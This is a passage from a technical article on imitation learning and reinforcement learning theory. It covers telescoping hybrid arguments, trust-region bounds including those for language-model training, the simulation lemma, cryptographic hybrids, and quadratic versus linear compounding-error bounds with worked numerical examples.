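The argument holds only if α is small in every state the learner reaches, including those the expert never visits. On the returnable road, the learner that never returns disagrees with the expert with probability 1 whenever it is off the road. The difference between the state distributions is still proportional to the error rate, but the cost of a decision off the road stays at 1 however rare errors become, so the remainder is only first order, like the gap itself.

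| Learner | Remainder at error rate 0.1 | Remainder at error rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Original road | −0.039 | −0.0004 |
| Returnable road, always returns | −0.019 | −0.0002 |
| Returnable road, never returns | 0.261 | 0.0296 |

For the learner that never returns, making the error rate ten times lower makes the remainder only about nine times smaller. At an error rate of 0.01, the gap is 0.0596 and the all-expert estimate is 0.030, so the estimate misses about half of the gap, and this remains true however low the error rate gets. More recordings of the expert don't help, because none of them shows the car off the road.

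### Using the approximation to improve a policy

Reinforcement learning researchers often use the all-expert estimate deliberately. The old policy, which has already collected data, takes the expert's place, and a proposed new policy takes the learner's. Researchers can sample the old policy's states and estimate its action values, but they don't have the new policy's states because they want to know whether it will do better before they run it. The estimated improvement, called the surrogate, is the all-expert estimate with its sign reversed.

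In 2002, Kakade and Langford made the surrogate safe by restricting how the policy changes. Their conservative policy iteration finds a policy that usually picks better actions, and follows it with a small probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. This mixture differs from the old policy by at most α in every state, visited or not, as the bound on the remainder requires.

As long as the new policy hasn't picked an action from the proposed policy, it has exactly the old policy's state distribution. Once it has, the proof assumes the worst case. The guaranteed improvement is a gain proportional to α minus a penalty roughly proportional to α², so a small enough α always helps if the average advantage is positive.

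The steps can be very small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the proposed actions have an average advantage of 0.1 on a scale where the best possible performance is 1. Kakade and Langford's formula then gives an α of 0.0025, so one decision in 400 comes from the proposed policy, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any two policies that choose actions at random, since mixtures are awkward to use with neural networks. In their version α is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. The surrogate can overstate the new policy's performance by at most

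4γα²/(1 − γ)² × the largest advantage of any action, in absolute value.

Their proof runs both policies with shared random numbers, as in the three steps above. They explain that the surrogate accounts for the first disagreement but not for later ones, so an error requires at least two disagreements in the same episode. If disagreements are rare in every state, the probability of two is of order α². But on the returnable road, leaving the road is the first disagreement, and the second always follows at the next step.

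With γ = 0.99, the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 39,600. Even if the policies differ by only 0.01, the penalty is almost four times the largest advantage. Schulman and colleagues note that the step sizes recommended by the theory would be very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises the surrogate while keeping the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one. The region is defined by the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Limiting the KL divergence also limits the total variation distance.

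Checking the divergence in every state is impractical, so TRPO limits the average divergence over the states the old policy visits. Schulman and colleagues call this a heuristic, and the proof doesn't cover it. In their experiments, it performed about as well as limiting the maximum divergence. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and it tended to improve steadily.

### Can average closeness replace closeness everywhere?

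Later work proved guarantees that use the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived an improvement bound with a penalty on the average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used a bound of this type to limit how much performance can fall in one trust-region step. These guarantees may seem to contradict the returnable road, where the average difference on the expert's states is small and the estimate still misses half the gap.

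The explanation is in the size of the penalty. Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026), in *Align and Filter*, state the 2017 bound with the penalty

2γ/(1 − γ)² × m × the average total variation distance on the old policy's states,

where m is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. If the policies are close everywhere, m is small too, and the penalty is second order. If they differ greatly in some rare state, m can stay large, and the penalty is only first order. The guarantee holds in both cases, but in the second it may be too weak to show that the new policy is better. A maximum over all states therefore remains in the formula, now applied to advantages.

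Honari and colleagues also consider a case with three policies. When many machines collect data at once, some of the data come from older versions of the policy being trained. If both the states and the action values come from the older versions, the lower bound on improvement contains a penalty even before the current policy changes. If the states come from the older versions but the values are those of the current policy, that penalty disappears. This is because a policy's own choices have an average advantage of zero in every state, so averaging over the wrong states adds no penalty until the policy changes. Their algorithm therefore corrects the values before training. It handled old data better than the standard method, PPO, on simulated robot tasks.

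### The bound at the length of a chatbot's answer

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Reinforcement learning for these models typically gives a single reward at the end. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the trust-region argument to an answer of T tokens with a reward between 0 and 1. If the old and new policies differ by at most ε in total variation at every token in every context, the standard bound on the surrogate's error is

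2T(T − 1)ε².

Because the reward comes only at the end, a single decision can change the total reward by at most 1, and the bound grows with the square of the length instead of the cube. The constant 2 is larger than necessary, since applying the three steps above to a reward between 0 and 1 gives T(T − 1)ε², which is half the stated bound.

The factor of two makes little difference at realistic lengths. Li and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,677 for an answer of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, which keeps ε below about 0.007. The reward can't exceed 1, so even half that bound would provide no information.

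They derive several tighter bounds. One replaces a worst-case factor with the total divergence over the whole answer, which is much smaller when only a few tokens differ. With a total divergence of 0.01, the best bound in the same example falls to 8.2, or 4.1 with more detailed information about the differences. These bounds are about 200 to 400 times tighter but still larger than the whole range of the reward. By the same formula, the bound falls below 1 only when the total divergence is below about 0.00015.

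All of these bounds still depend on the largest divergence at any token, and Li and colleagues prove that limiting the average divergence doesn't limit this maximum. In their proof, the policies have a divergence of 1 in one context, which occurs with probability p, and are identical everywhere else. As p shrinks, the average goes to zero while the maximum remains 1. The state off the returnable road plays the same role as this context.

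Their remedy is to discard an entire answer from training if any token in it exceeds a divergence limit. This removes the answers in which they can detect a large difference, but they can't detect one in a context that the old policy didn't produce in the current batch. The new policy may well produce that context later.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same 2T(T − 1) bound, multiplied by the largest possible absolute reward. It also proves a bound that needs only the old policy's contexts: four times the largest absolute reward, times the total variation distance summed over each answer's tokens and averaged over answers. In the 4,096-token example, this second bound is about 116 if every token reaches the limit, and less otherwise. That is smaller than the squared bound's 1,677 because the second bound grows with ε rather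 than ε², and ε × T is large here. For very small differences between the policies, the squared bound would be tighter.

Qi and colleagues also argue that PPO measures closeness badly. PPO uses the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the token the model produced, and stops encouraging a change once the ratio leaves a set range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the range, although it moves less than 1 per cent of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of about 0.81, which PPO allows, although it moves 19 per cent. Their algorithm estimates the divergence itself, and in tests on competition mathematics it trained more stably and scored higher than ratio-based methods.

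## Where else is one-at-a-time replacement used?

The swap needs two objects made of matching parts and a number defined for every mixture of them, so it isn't limited to policies. In probability theory, Jarl Lindeberg proved a central limit theorem in 1922 by replacing the terms of a sum, one at a time, with normally distributed terms of the same mean and variance. Cryptographers often use the technique, which they call the hybrid argument.

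### Replacing pseudorandom blocks

A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random string, the seed, into a longer block of bits. The block can't be truly random, because there are far fewer seeds than possible blocks, but for encryption it is enough that no efficient test can distinguish it from truly random bits. A test is a program that reads the bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the absolute difference between its probability of outputting 1 on pseudorandom bits and on truly random ones.

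Suppose no efficient test has an advantage above ε on a single block, and a user generates n blocks from n independent seeds. To check the whole string, write G for a generated block and R for a truly random one. With three blocks the row of hybrids is

GGG → RGG → RRG → RRR.

Let pⱼ be the probability that a given test outputs 1 when the first j blocks are truly random. The sum telescopes as before:

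p₀ − pₙ = Σⱼ [pⱼ₋₁ − pⱼ], with j running from 1 to n.

Any test that separates two neighbours also gives a test for a single block:

1. Take one unknown block, which is either generated or truly random.
2. Put j − 1 truly random blocks in front of it and n − j generated blocks, made from fresh seeds, behind it.
3. Run the original test on the whole string. If the unknown block came from the generator, the test outputs 1 with probability pⱼ₋₁, and otherwise with probability pⱼ.

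The new test has advantage |pⱼ₋₁ − pⱼ| on one block, so this difference is at most ε, and the advantage on the whole string is at most nε. Conversely, if a test has advantage δ on the whole string, some neighbouring pair differs by at least δ/n. There is no need to know which pair, because putting the unknown block in a random position averages the n differences and gives an advantage of exactly δ/n. Ross and Bagnell's choice of a random time step works the same way.

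With ε = 2⁻⁸⁰ and about a million blocks, nε is about 2⁻⁶⁰, which is still negligible. With ε = 0.001 and a thousand blocks, nε is 1 and the bound is useless.

### How this differs from swapping policies

For any one test, as for policies, the signed differences in the telescoping sum add up exactly to the total difference. The inequality comes from knowing only that each difference is at most ε in size. Suppose a faulty generator produces one-bit blocks that are 1 with probability 0.6, so that ε = 0.1, and a test checks whether the first of two blocks is 1 and the second is 0. The test passes with probability 0.24 when both blocks are faulty, 0.20 after the first is replaced with a uniform random bit, and 0.25 after both are replaced. The changes of −0.04 and +0.05 partly cancel, leaving a total difference of 0.01, although nε is 0.2. Even the best test for this pair, which checks whether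 both bits are 1, has an advantage of only 0.11.

A cryptographic proof has to cover every efficient test, including tests nobody has thought of yet, so it can't calculate the terms one by one. The test built in step 2 must also be efficient, so producing the other n − 1 blocks must take little computation. The policy identities concern one reward function at a time, and they hold even if nobody can run the hybrids. Ross and colleagues' bound is closer to the cryptographic version because it covers every bounded cost function.

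The blocks are also independent of each other, so they can be replaced in any order, whereas only two orders of swapping policies give simple terms. Order matters for a generator designed by Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, in which each stage produces a block and the seed for the next stage. The proof has to replace the first stage first, because the generator's guarantee covers only truly random seeds, and the second stage has such a seed only once the first stage's output is truly random.

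### Can a proof avoid the factor n?

In *On Beating the Hybrid Argument*, Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues (2013) attribute the factor to the method's lack of assumptions about the blocks or the test. They study generators that output a random string x together with a label f(x), where small circuits can barely predict f. They ask whether many such pairs look like random strings with random labels.

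One example shows that the loss can actually occur. The label is 0 if the first few bits of x are all 0, and otherwise comes from a function that no small circuit can distinguish from random. With eleven leading bits, for instance, one string in 2,048 has a predictable label. A test can look for a string that starts with eleven zeros and has the label 1. Such a pair never occurs with true labels, and occurs with probability 1/4,096 when the labels are random. Given one pair, no small circuit can distinguish true labels from random ones noticeably better than this test does.

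On 410 independent pairs, this test has an advantage of 0.095, close to the hybrid bound of 410/4,096, or 0.100. On 12,288 pairs, its advantage is 0.95. A proof that uses only the difficulty of predicting f would also apply to this function, so such a proof can't avoid the factor.

Fefferman and colleagues therefore look for functions with an extra property they call resamplability. A function is resamplable if a simple procedure can turn one labelled string into a fresh random one whose label is correct exactly when the original label was. Parity, which is 1 if a string contains an odd number of ones, has this property. The procedure flips a random selection of the bits, and flips the label too if it flipped an odd number of bits.

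With such a procedure, the proof can make all the replacements at once. Random labels are each independently right or wrong. So if a test distinguishes k correctly labelled strings from k randomly labelled ones, it does at least as well when the random labels are replaced by some fixed pattern of right and wrong labels. The proof starts with one string whose label may be right or wrong, resamples it separately into every position where the pattern has a wrong label, and fills the other positions with correct examples. If the original label was right, all k labels are right, and if it was wrong, the labels follow the fixed pattern. The test therefore distinguishes a right label from a wrong one with its full advantage, without losing a factor of k.

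For parity on m-bit strings and a standard class of shallow circuits, the hybrid argument gives a useful bound for only about √m strings. Fefferman and colleagues allow the number of strings to grow faster than any fixed power of m. They prove a similar result for majority, the function that outputs the more common bit, although they know of no exact resampling procedure for it.

The factor is still a problem. In *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms*, Doron, Zuckerman and colleagues (2026) call the hybrid argument a key obstacle to building nearly optimal generators from standard assumptions. They avoid the argument for randomized algorithms that are insensitive, meaning that if a random string leads to a correct answer, flipping one randomly chosen bit probably gives another string that does. For these algorithms they construct objects weaker than a full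 generator, such as hitting sets, which are collections of strings guaranteed to include one that leads to a correct answer.

A similar factor of n arises in cryptography when an attacker can steal some of the keys in a system with n users. *Count Corruptions, Not Users* (Bellare, Riepel and colleagues, 2024) reduces this factor to the number of stolen keys, which is usually much smaller in practice. Each of these improvements relies on a specific property of the function, the algorithm or the attack.

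### Swapping the environment

A simulator predicts what happens next in the real environment, but never perfectly. Suppose a policy π drives on a real road and in a simulator, with the same rewards and starting states in both. A hybrid follows π throughout, but uses the real road for the first t state transitions and the simulator for the rest.

Write J(π) for the real expected total reward and J̃(π) for the simulator's prediction. Let Ṽₜ₊₁(s) be the reward the simulator predicts from step t + 1 onwards if π continues from state s, with Ṽ equal to 0 after the last step. The telescoping sum becomes

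**J̃(π) − J(π) = Σₜ (average over the states and actions of π at step t on the real road) of [average Ṽₜ₊₁ after a simulated transition − average Ṽₜ₊₁ after a real one].**

Both sides of each difference use the same action, and only the next state changes. The states come from reality and the values from the simulator, which is convenient because one can record real drives and calculate the values on a computer. Exchanging the two environments gives the other order, with simulated states and real values.

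*Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) proves the discounted version for any two models and compares the proof to Kakade and Langford's. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the finite-horizon version for environments without randomness and calls it the "Telescoping or Simulation Lemma". The real drives have to come from π itself, which is a problem while π is still being trained. The 2018 framework therefore uses drives by a recent policy and keeps the new policy within a set distance of it, much like a trust-region method.

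Most papers use the name simulation lemma for an upper bound, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh on exploration. Let p be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and the real next-state probabilities in any state. With rewards between 0 and 1, a misplaced transition at step t can change the total by at most H − t, and adding up the steps gives

|J̃(π) − J(π)| ≤ p × H(H − 1)/2.

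Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this can be far too high. The bound treats every step as if it could misplace another p of the probability, even after most of it has already been misplaced. They instead track the overlap between the real and simulated state distributions. Each transition preserves at least a fraction 1 − p of the overlap, so at least (1 − p)ᵗ remains after t transitions. The states in the overlap earn the same rewards in both environments, which leads to

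|J̃(π) − J(π)| ≤ H − [1 − (1 − p)ᴴ]/p.

For a drive of 1,200 steps, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Simulator error p | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 719 | 501 |
| 0.01 | 7,194 | 1,100 |

The first reward is the same in both environments, so the totals can differ by at most 1,199, and the standard bound in the second row is useless.

Lobel and Parr's bound can't be improved without further assumptions. In their example, the real car stays on the road and earns 1 at every step, while the simulated car leaves the road for good with probability p after each step. With p = 0.1 and H = 3, the real total is 3 and the simulated total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Their bound equals the difference, 0.29, while the standard bound is 0.30. The identity also gives 0.29, from terms of size 0.19 and 0.10. The standard bound replaces the first term with 0.20 because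 it treats the last two rewards as certain for a simulated car still on the road after step 1.

Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is the best linear approximation to theirs near zero error, and that it becomes loose as the error or the horizon grows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites them as evidence that the standard bound's dependence on the horizon and the error is tight, but this is true only when the error is very small.

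One can also swap the policy and the environment together. *Optimism in Face of a Context* (2022) gives an identity for this, with one sum for the differences between the policies' actions and another for the differences between the environments' rewards and transitions. Both sums use the states of one policy in its own environment and the values of the other policy in the other environment. For the car with a learner's sign, where other drivers react to who is driving, the first sum contains the effect of the learner's decisions and the second contains the effect of the sign.

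### Replacing the value function with any baseline

In the learner-first identity, the expert appears only through its values. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, replace these values with an arbitrary function fₜ(s) of the state and the time step, which has to be 0 after the last step. For any policy π,

**J(π) − (average of f₁ over the starting states) = Σₜ (average over the episodes of π) of [rₜ + fₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − fₜ(sₜ)].**

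The proof is one line, because every f except the first cancels. In hybrid t, π acts for t steps and then receives a final reward of fₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) in place of the remaining rewards, so the hybrids are no longer policies. If f is the expert's value function and π is the learner, the result is the learner-first identity with its sign reversed. The equation holds for every f but is useful only if f is well chosen. If f is 0 everywhere, for example, the equation only restates that J(π) is the expected sum of the rewards.

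Cheng and colleagues credit the result to Kakade and Langford and to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and others on reward shaping, which means changing the rewards to make learning easier. The bracketed term is a shaped reward. Its total over an episode differs from the total of the original rewards only by the value of f at the start, so the best policy stays the same.

The general version helps when there are several experts and none is best everywhere. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, one expert always goes left and the other always goes right, and each earns 1/2. Switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns the maximum of 1. Their baseline fₜ(s) is the value of the best expert from state s onwards. This is generally not the value function of any single expert, so the usual identity doesn't apply.

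Consider a policy that always chooses the action with the highest expected rₜ + fₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁). In any state s, it could take the action of the expert who is best there. That expert's reward plus its own value in the next state averages fₜ(s), and fₜ₊₁ is at least as high as the expert's value in that next state. The average bracket is therefore never negative, so the policy does at least as well as every expert from every state.

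Despite its guarantee, this method is not always the best way to combine the experts. In another example it earns 3/4, while a policy that follows the best expert in each state earns the maximum. Exchanging some of the rewards reverses the ranking.

In practice the experts' values are unknown, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them by running hybrids of the learner and an expert. In each training episode, the learner acts up to a random step, then a randomly chosen expert finishes the episode. The method uses the rewards from these episodes and doesn't require observing the experts' actions.

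## How bad can a learner be that rarely errs on the expert's states?

Usually the only number we know for a cloned learner is ε, the rate at which it disagrees with the expert on the expert's states. The expert-first identity uses the same states, so we can use it to bound the performance gap in terms of ε by replacing the learner's unknown action values with the worst possible ones.

### From the identity to a bound

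Suppose the expert is deterministic. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner picks a different action at step t, in a state drawn from dᴱₜ. The disagreement rate ε is the average of ε₁, …, ε_H, so these add up to Hε. The term for step t in the identity is the average over dᴱₜ of

Qᴸₜ(s, E) − Qᴸₜ(s, L).

If the learner picks the expert's action, the difference is zero. If it picks another action, the two action values still lie between 0 and H − t + 1, the number of rewards left, so they differ by at most that much. The term is therefore at most εₜ(H − t + 1), and adding up the steps gives

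**J(E) − J(L) ≤ Σₜ εₜ(H − t + 1).**

An early disagreement can cost more than a late one, but the average rate doesn't show when the disagreements happen. Treating each as if it could cost all H rewards gives H × Hε, or H²ε. The gap also can't exceed H, the largest possible total reward, so

**J(E) − J(L) ≤ min(H, H²ε).**

Ross and Bagnell published this quadratic bound in 2010. If the rate is the same at every step, the first inequality gives εH(H + 1)/2, which is about half of H²ε for long horizons.

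The quadratic bound is informative only if ε is below 1/H. In the one-minute drive with 1,200 steps, the learner must agree with the expert on more than 99.9 per cent of decisions before the bound rules out total failure.

### The same bound from the first error

A second proof needs no action values. As before, run both policies with the same random events, so that they earn the same rewards until their first disagreement. If they first disagree at step t, the learner can miss at most the remaining H − t + 1 rewards. With fₜ as the probability that the first disagreement comes at step t,

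J(E) − J(L) ≤ Σₜ fₜ(H − t + 1).

At the first disagreement, the learner is still in the state the expert has reached. Every first disagreement at step t is therefore included in εₜ, so fₜ is at most εₜ and the earlier bound follows. The probabilities fₜ add up to at most 1, so the limit of H also follows.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, use a simpler version of this argument. They divide episodes into those with no disagreement, which are equally likely under both policies, and those with at least one. The second group has probability at most Hε, and each of its episodes loses at most H, which again gives a bound of H²ε. Their version ignores the time of the first error, so it lacks the factor-of-two improvement that the sharper bound gives when the rate is constant.

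For a numerical example, take the original road, which a car can never rejoin, with H = 100 and ε = 0.01. The learner errs independently at each step, so fₜ = 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹. The gap is

100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 37.2.

The sharper bound is 50.5 and the plain bound is 100. Both are loose for this learner, but other learners with the same disagreement rate reach them on the same road.

| Learner's errors on the expert's states | Disagreement rate | Gap |
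|---|---|---|
| Always at the last step, never before | 0.01 | 1 |
| Independently, with probability 0.01 at each step | 0.01 | 37.2 |
| Exactly once per drive, equally often at each step | 0.01 | 50.5 |
| Always at the first step, never after | 0.01 | 100 |

The third learner drives 100 equally common routes and makes its only error on route k at step k, so at every step it errs on one route in a hundred. Its losses are 100, 99, and so on down to 1, with an average of 50.5. The second learner's independent errors do less damage because about 37 per cent of its drives have no error, and when a drive has several, only the first matters.

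A held-out test that reports only the average rate gives all four learners the same score, although their gaps range from 1 to 100. Reporting the rate at each step would identify the first and last learners but would not distinguish the middle two from each other.

The gap grows with the square of the horizon only while most drives contain no error. Once nearly every drive ends in failure, each extra step adds at most one more lost reward. For the learner with independent errors, the gap is 0.53 at a horizon of 10, 37.2 at 100 and 901 at 1,000, so the first tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies it by about 70 and the second by only about 24.

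### Errors in sequence labelling

Matti Kääriäinen gave a worst case in 2006 for programs that label a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time. In his setting each label is 0 or 1, and the program predicts it from the current input and the previous label. During training the program sees the correct previous label, but in use it has only its own prediction. If the error rate in training is ε, the expected number of wrong labels in a sequence of length T can be, in the formula that Ross and colleagues quote,

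T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 28.7 wrong labels.

The formula describes, for example, a task in which each input shows only whether the label changes or stays the same. If the program has the previous label wrong and reads the input correctly, the next label is wrong too. If it misreads the input, the two errors cancel and the next label is right. The probability pₜ that label t is wrong therefore follows

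pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − ε) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)ε, starting from p₀ = 0,

which gives pₜ = [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ]/2. Adding this up over the sequence gives the formula above. In the example, the probability of a wrong label rises from 1 per cent at the first element to 43 per cent at the hundredth.

A reply to the blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* explains that the growth slows because errors cancel. The number of wrong labels is roughly εT²/2 for short sequences but approaches T/2 for long ones. On the road, a second error cannot undo the first, so the gap there was 37.2 rather than 28.7.

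The blog post also describes how a program can avoid the quadratic growth by predicting each label from the whole input sequence, without using its own earlier labels. An error then can't spread, so an error rate of 0.01 means one wrong label in a hundred on average. But each prediction has to take far more inputs into account, which can make a low error rate harder to achieve. A driving program doesn't have this option, because its earlier steering determines what the camera sees now.

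### A tight bound on an easy task

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper contains an imitation example that reaches the plain bound. Ross and colleagues quote the result in costs, and in rewards it becomes

J(L) = (1 − εH) × J(E).

The learner performs as if it earned nothing with probability εH and otherwise did as well as the expert. If the expert earns the maximum of H, the gap is exactly H²ε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, εH is 1 and the learner earns nothing, like the learner in the table that always errs at the first step.

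Rajaraman and colleagues object that this example shows little about how hard imitation is, because behaviour cloning solves it exactly after a single recorded episode. The damage in the example comes from a learner assumed to err at a particular rate, and ordinary training on the recordings wouldn't produce that learner.

As an example, the first-step learner in the table has the same weakness. If every drive starts in the same state, one recording shows the right first action, and a learner that copies it never makes the error that causes the large loss. The bound is tight in the sense that a learner with this disagreement rate can lose this much. Whether the task is hard depends on how low a training method can get the disagreement rate with a limited number of recordings.

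### How many recordings are enough?

Rajaraman and colleagues answer this for a deterministic expert and a finite number of states, S. The learner receives N recorded episodes of the expert and has no other contact with the environment. The expert may act differently in the same state at different time steps, so each episode provides only one example for each step. The learner copies the expert's action in every state and time step that appears in the recordings, and may do anything elsewhere.

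This learner can disagree with the expert only in a state that no recording contains at that step. Suppose the expert reaches a certain state at step t with probability p. All N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so on average it adds at most p(1 − p)ᴺ to the disagreement rate. This product is small for every p, because recordings rarely miss a common state and the expert rarely reaches an uncommon one. It is largest when p is 1/(N + 1), and it never exceeds 4/(9N). Adding up the S states gives

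average disagreement rate ≤ 4S/(9N).

The quadratic bound then limits the expected gap to a fixed constant times SH²/N. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible actions, because one recording is enough to show which action a deterministic expert takes.

The rate of 4S/(9N) applies at every step, so the sharper bound also holds. With 1,000 states and a horizon of 100, about 44,000 recordings guarantee an average disagreement rate of at most 0.01. Guaranteeing an average gap of at most 1 takes about 2.2 million recordings, or 8.9 million if the horizon is 200. Far fewer are enough if the expert visits only a few of the states, because states the expert never reaches add nothing to the disagreement rate.

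These guarantees are averages over the possible sets of recordings, so an unlucky set could give a worse result. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It has an extra term of order √S × H² × log(H/δ)/N, which is smaller than the main term when there are many states and δ isn't extremely small.

### A problem that no learner can solve well

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that even a better method than copying can't avoid the factor H² in general. For every learner and every N, there is a problem with a deterministic expert in which the expected gap is at least of the order of min(H, SH²/N).

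Their construction is a version of the original road in which the state changes at random:

- One state is a ditch, where every action earns 0 and the car stays for the rest of the episode.
- In any other state, the expert's action earns 1, and chance then picks the next state from a fixed distribution that never includes the ditch.
- Any other action earns 0 and puts the car in the ditch.
- The expert's action is chosen at random in advance for each state and step, so knowing one of these actions reveals nothing about the others.
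- Of the states outside the ditch, one is common and the other S − 2 are rare, with probability 1/(N + 1) each.

In an example with 102 states, two actions, 999 recordings and a horizon of 100, each of the 100 rare states has probability 0.001. At any given step, a particular rare state is missing from the recordings with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.37, so the learner meets an unfamiliar state with probability 0.037. It can only guess there and is wrong half the time, so its error rate is about 0.018 per step. The formula for the original road then gives an average gap of about 55 out of 100.

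No other learner can do better on average over the possible experts, because none of the 99,900 expert decisions in the recordings helps with a guess in an unfamiliar state.

The construction depends on the number of recordings, N, because it makes the rare states just rare enough that they are often absent from the recordings. With 9,999 recordings of the same problem, the average gap falls to about 0.01, since almost every rare state now appears at every step. The lower bound still holds for N = 9,999, but proving it requires a different problem with rarer states. SH²/N therefore describes the gap on the worst problem for each N. On any single problem, the gap may fall much faster as N grows.

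### Why asking the expert doesn't help here

The lower bound also covers interactive learners, which act for N episodes and may question the expert along the way.

This freedom doesn't help on the ditch problem. If the learner tries an action other than the expert's, it lands in the ditch and learns nothing more in that episode about the expert's choices elsewhere. The learner gets the most information by asking the expert at every step and following the answer, which produces the same data as N recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that DAgger and similar methods can't improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

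This is consistent with the driving experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which examples from the learner's own states raised the pass rate. The expert can't help in the ditch because no action leads out, but on a real road it can often show how to get back into the lane.

### What changes if the learner knows the dynamics?

A learner can also gain information from an accurate simulator. Rajaraman and colleagues study a learner that knows the probabilities of the starting states and of every move from one state to the next, but not the rewards. On the ditch problem, such a learner can work out the expert's actions. The expert never enters the ditch in the recordings, and the learner can use the simulator to find which action avoids it in every state, including those missing from the recordings.

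For the general case, they propose an algorithm called Mimic-MD. It splits the recordings into two halves and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half at that step. In the remaining states, it chooses actions by comparing how often each state-action pair occurs at each step in the learner's simulated episodes and in the second half of the recordings. This comparison counts only episodes that have already passed through a state missing from the first half, because the learner copies the expert until then.

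The expected gap is then at most of the order of SH^(3/2)/N. The exponent comes from how few episodes need matching:

1. The expert meets a state missing from the first half with a probability of order S/N at each step, so at most a fraction of order SH/N of the expert's episodes need matching.
2. If a fraction m of episodes is spread over S states, estimating how often each state occurs from N recordings gives a total error of order √(Sm/N). With m = SH/N, this is S√H/N.
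3. Such an error at one step changes the expected reward at that step by at most the same order. Adding up H steps gives S√H/N × H, or SH^(3/2)/N.

The third step bounds the rewards separately at each time step, so no error gets multiplied by the number of time steps left. This is possible because the learner can calculate how its policy will affect later states, whereas a learner with only recordings has to assume the worst case.

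Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than SH²/N by a factor of √H, which is 10 for a horizon of 100 and about 35 for the 1,200-step drive. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a bound of order H√(S/N) for the same algorithm. This bound grows only linearly with the horizon but shrinks more slowly as N increases, so it is tighter only when there are fewer than about SH recordings.

Mimic-MD can take a lot of computation to run, because choosing the remaining actions means minimising an expression that contains polynomials of degree H. The guarantee still holds for an approximate solution, but the solution's error is added to the bound. An imperfect simulator loosens the bound in a similar way.

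A learner that knows the dynamics perfectly still needs recordings. In another construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, the state stays the same throughout an episode whatever the learner does, and only the expert's action earns a reward. A simulator therefore doesn't help the learner find the right action. If an episode starts in a state that the recordings miss, which can happen with probability of order S/N, the learner has to guess at all H steps. This gives a lower bound of order SH/N, a factor of √H below what Mimic-MD guarantees.

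## When does the chance to recover make the gap smaller?

The quadratic bound covers the case where a single error loses every later reward. On most roads an error loses less, because a good driver could steer back into the lane. The learner-first order can reflect this, since its action values measure the expected reward when the expert takes over right after the learner's decision.

### A bound that grows linearly

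The recoverability constant μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from the next step on:

μ = the largest value of Qᴱₜ(s, E) − Qᴱₜ(s, a) over all steps t, states s and actions a.

Suppose again that the expert is deterministic. The learner-first term for step t is the average over dᴸₜ of Qᴱₜ(s, E) − Qᴱₜ(s, L). The difference is zero if the learner picks the expert's action and at most μ if it picks another. The term is therefore at most μ times the probability that the two disagree at step t, and adding up the H steps gives

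**J(E) − J(L) ≤ μHε.**

Ross and colleagues proved this bound in 2011. Here ε is the average disagreement rate on the learner's own states, because the learner-first order takes its states from dᴸₜ. Held-out recordings of the expert don't measure this rate.

If μ and ε stay the same, doubling the horizon doubles this bound but quadruples H²ε. Whether μ stays the same depends on the environment and the expert. On the original road, a wrong action at the first step loses all H rewards even if the expert takes over at once, so μ = H and the bound is H²ε again. On the returnable road, where one action brings the car back, the expert recovers at the next step, so μ = 1.

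Ross and colleagues point to a case between these extremes: environments that mix fast under the expert, where the expert's state a few steps from now hardly depends on its state now. A competent driver who starts 20 centimetres too far left will be in about the same place ten seconds later as one who starts in the middle of the lane. Suppose a wrong action lowers the expected reward by at most 1 at first, and the loss shrinks by at least a tenth with each further step. The total loss is then at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, however long the drive. For the one-minute drive with 1,200 steps, μ is at most 10 instead of 1,200.

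The constant also depends on the reward. If each step earns 1 for matching the expert's action and 0 otherwise, one wrong action lowers the total reward by exactly 1, since the expert always matches itself afterwards. The gap is then the expected number of disagreements, Hε, so the bound holds with equality.

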